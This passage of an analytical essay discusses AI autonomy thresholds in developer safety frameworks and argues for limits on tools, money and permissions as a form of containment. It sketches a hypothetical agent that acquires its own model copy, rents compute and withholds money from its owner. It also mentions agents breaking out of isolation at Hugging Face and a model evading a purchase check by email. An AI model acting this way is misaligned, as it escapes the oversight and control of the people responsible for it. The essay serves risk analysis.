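These thresholds may no longer be in force. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and an Axios report from August is titled *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

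The later frameworks therefore concentrate on recursive self-improvement rather than autonomy, the other capability that worries Suleyman. This makes sense because a company can test whether a model does the work of the company's own researchers, and a model that speeds up AI research could make every other risk arrive sooner. Autonomy is harder to test because the word has several senses, including one that covers a thermostat and another that may exclude even the best current agents.

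The 2023 and 2024 thresholds, however, were better at describing how a business could become dangerous. If the colander agent turned $100,000 into $1 million with minimal oversight, it would have shown that it could obtain money, hire people and deal with strangers over several months. To survive on its own, it would also need to obtain a copy of the underlying model, rent computers to run it, and withhold the money from its owner. An ordinary business agent can't obtain a copy, because the model runs on its developer's computers and the agent only has access to the model's answers.

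So running a business does not cross any of these thresholds by itself. A company that saw a model pass Suleyman's test would still have reason to investigate further, since some of the other abilities these thresholds require involve computer security, where the same models are improving.

### Limits on tools, money and permissions

The strongest argument against worrying about whether a system counts as autonomous is that the answer is a poor guide to how much damage it can do. Suppose one AI chooses a new goal for itself every morning but can only write in a text file that nobody reads. Another always follows its owner's goal but has a company credit card, an internet connection and permission to run any code. The first is more autonomous in Suleyman's 2023 sense, but almost anyone would consider it safer.

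On this view, the owner of the colander firm should focus on what the agent can access rather than whether it is autonomous. A spending cap and a list of approved suppliers work whatever the agent's goals are. If it can't run code, it can't do much with a password it finds by accident. Suleyman's recent emphasis on containment is partly an argument of this kind, because people can decide which tools a system may use without settling what its goals are.

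But limits on money do little to prevent some of the worst outcomes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need a budget, and capping an agent's spending while letting it run code on the open internet would do little more than limit the firm's financial losses. For catastrophic risks, access to computers, weapons-related knowledge and other AIs probably matters more than access to money.

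Limits also have to work against the system they are meant to restrain. Those 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated too. A check on purchase orders is enough for an agent that never tries to get around it, but a more capable model might find that it can accept a price by email instead. The danger then depends on the model's skill and what it will do to complete its task, as well as the permissions it starts with. This is one reason autonomy still matters, at least in the sense of choosing one's own steps, because people have to anticipate more of those steps when a system chooses them more freely.

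Owners also face the pressure that Gwern described, since each limit has some drawback for them and a competitor may already have dropped it. An owner who is committing the fraud has no reason to set limits at all, so they would have to come from someone else, such as the company that hosts the model or the bank that issues the card.
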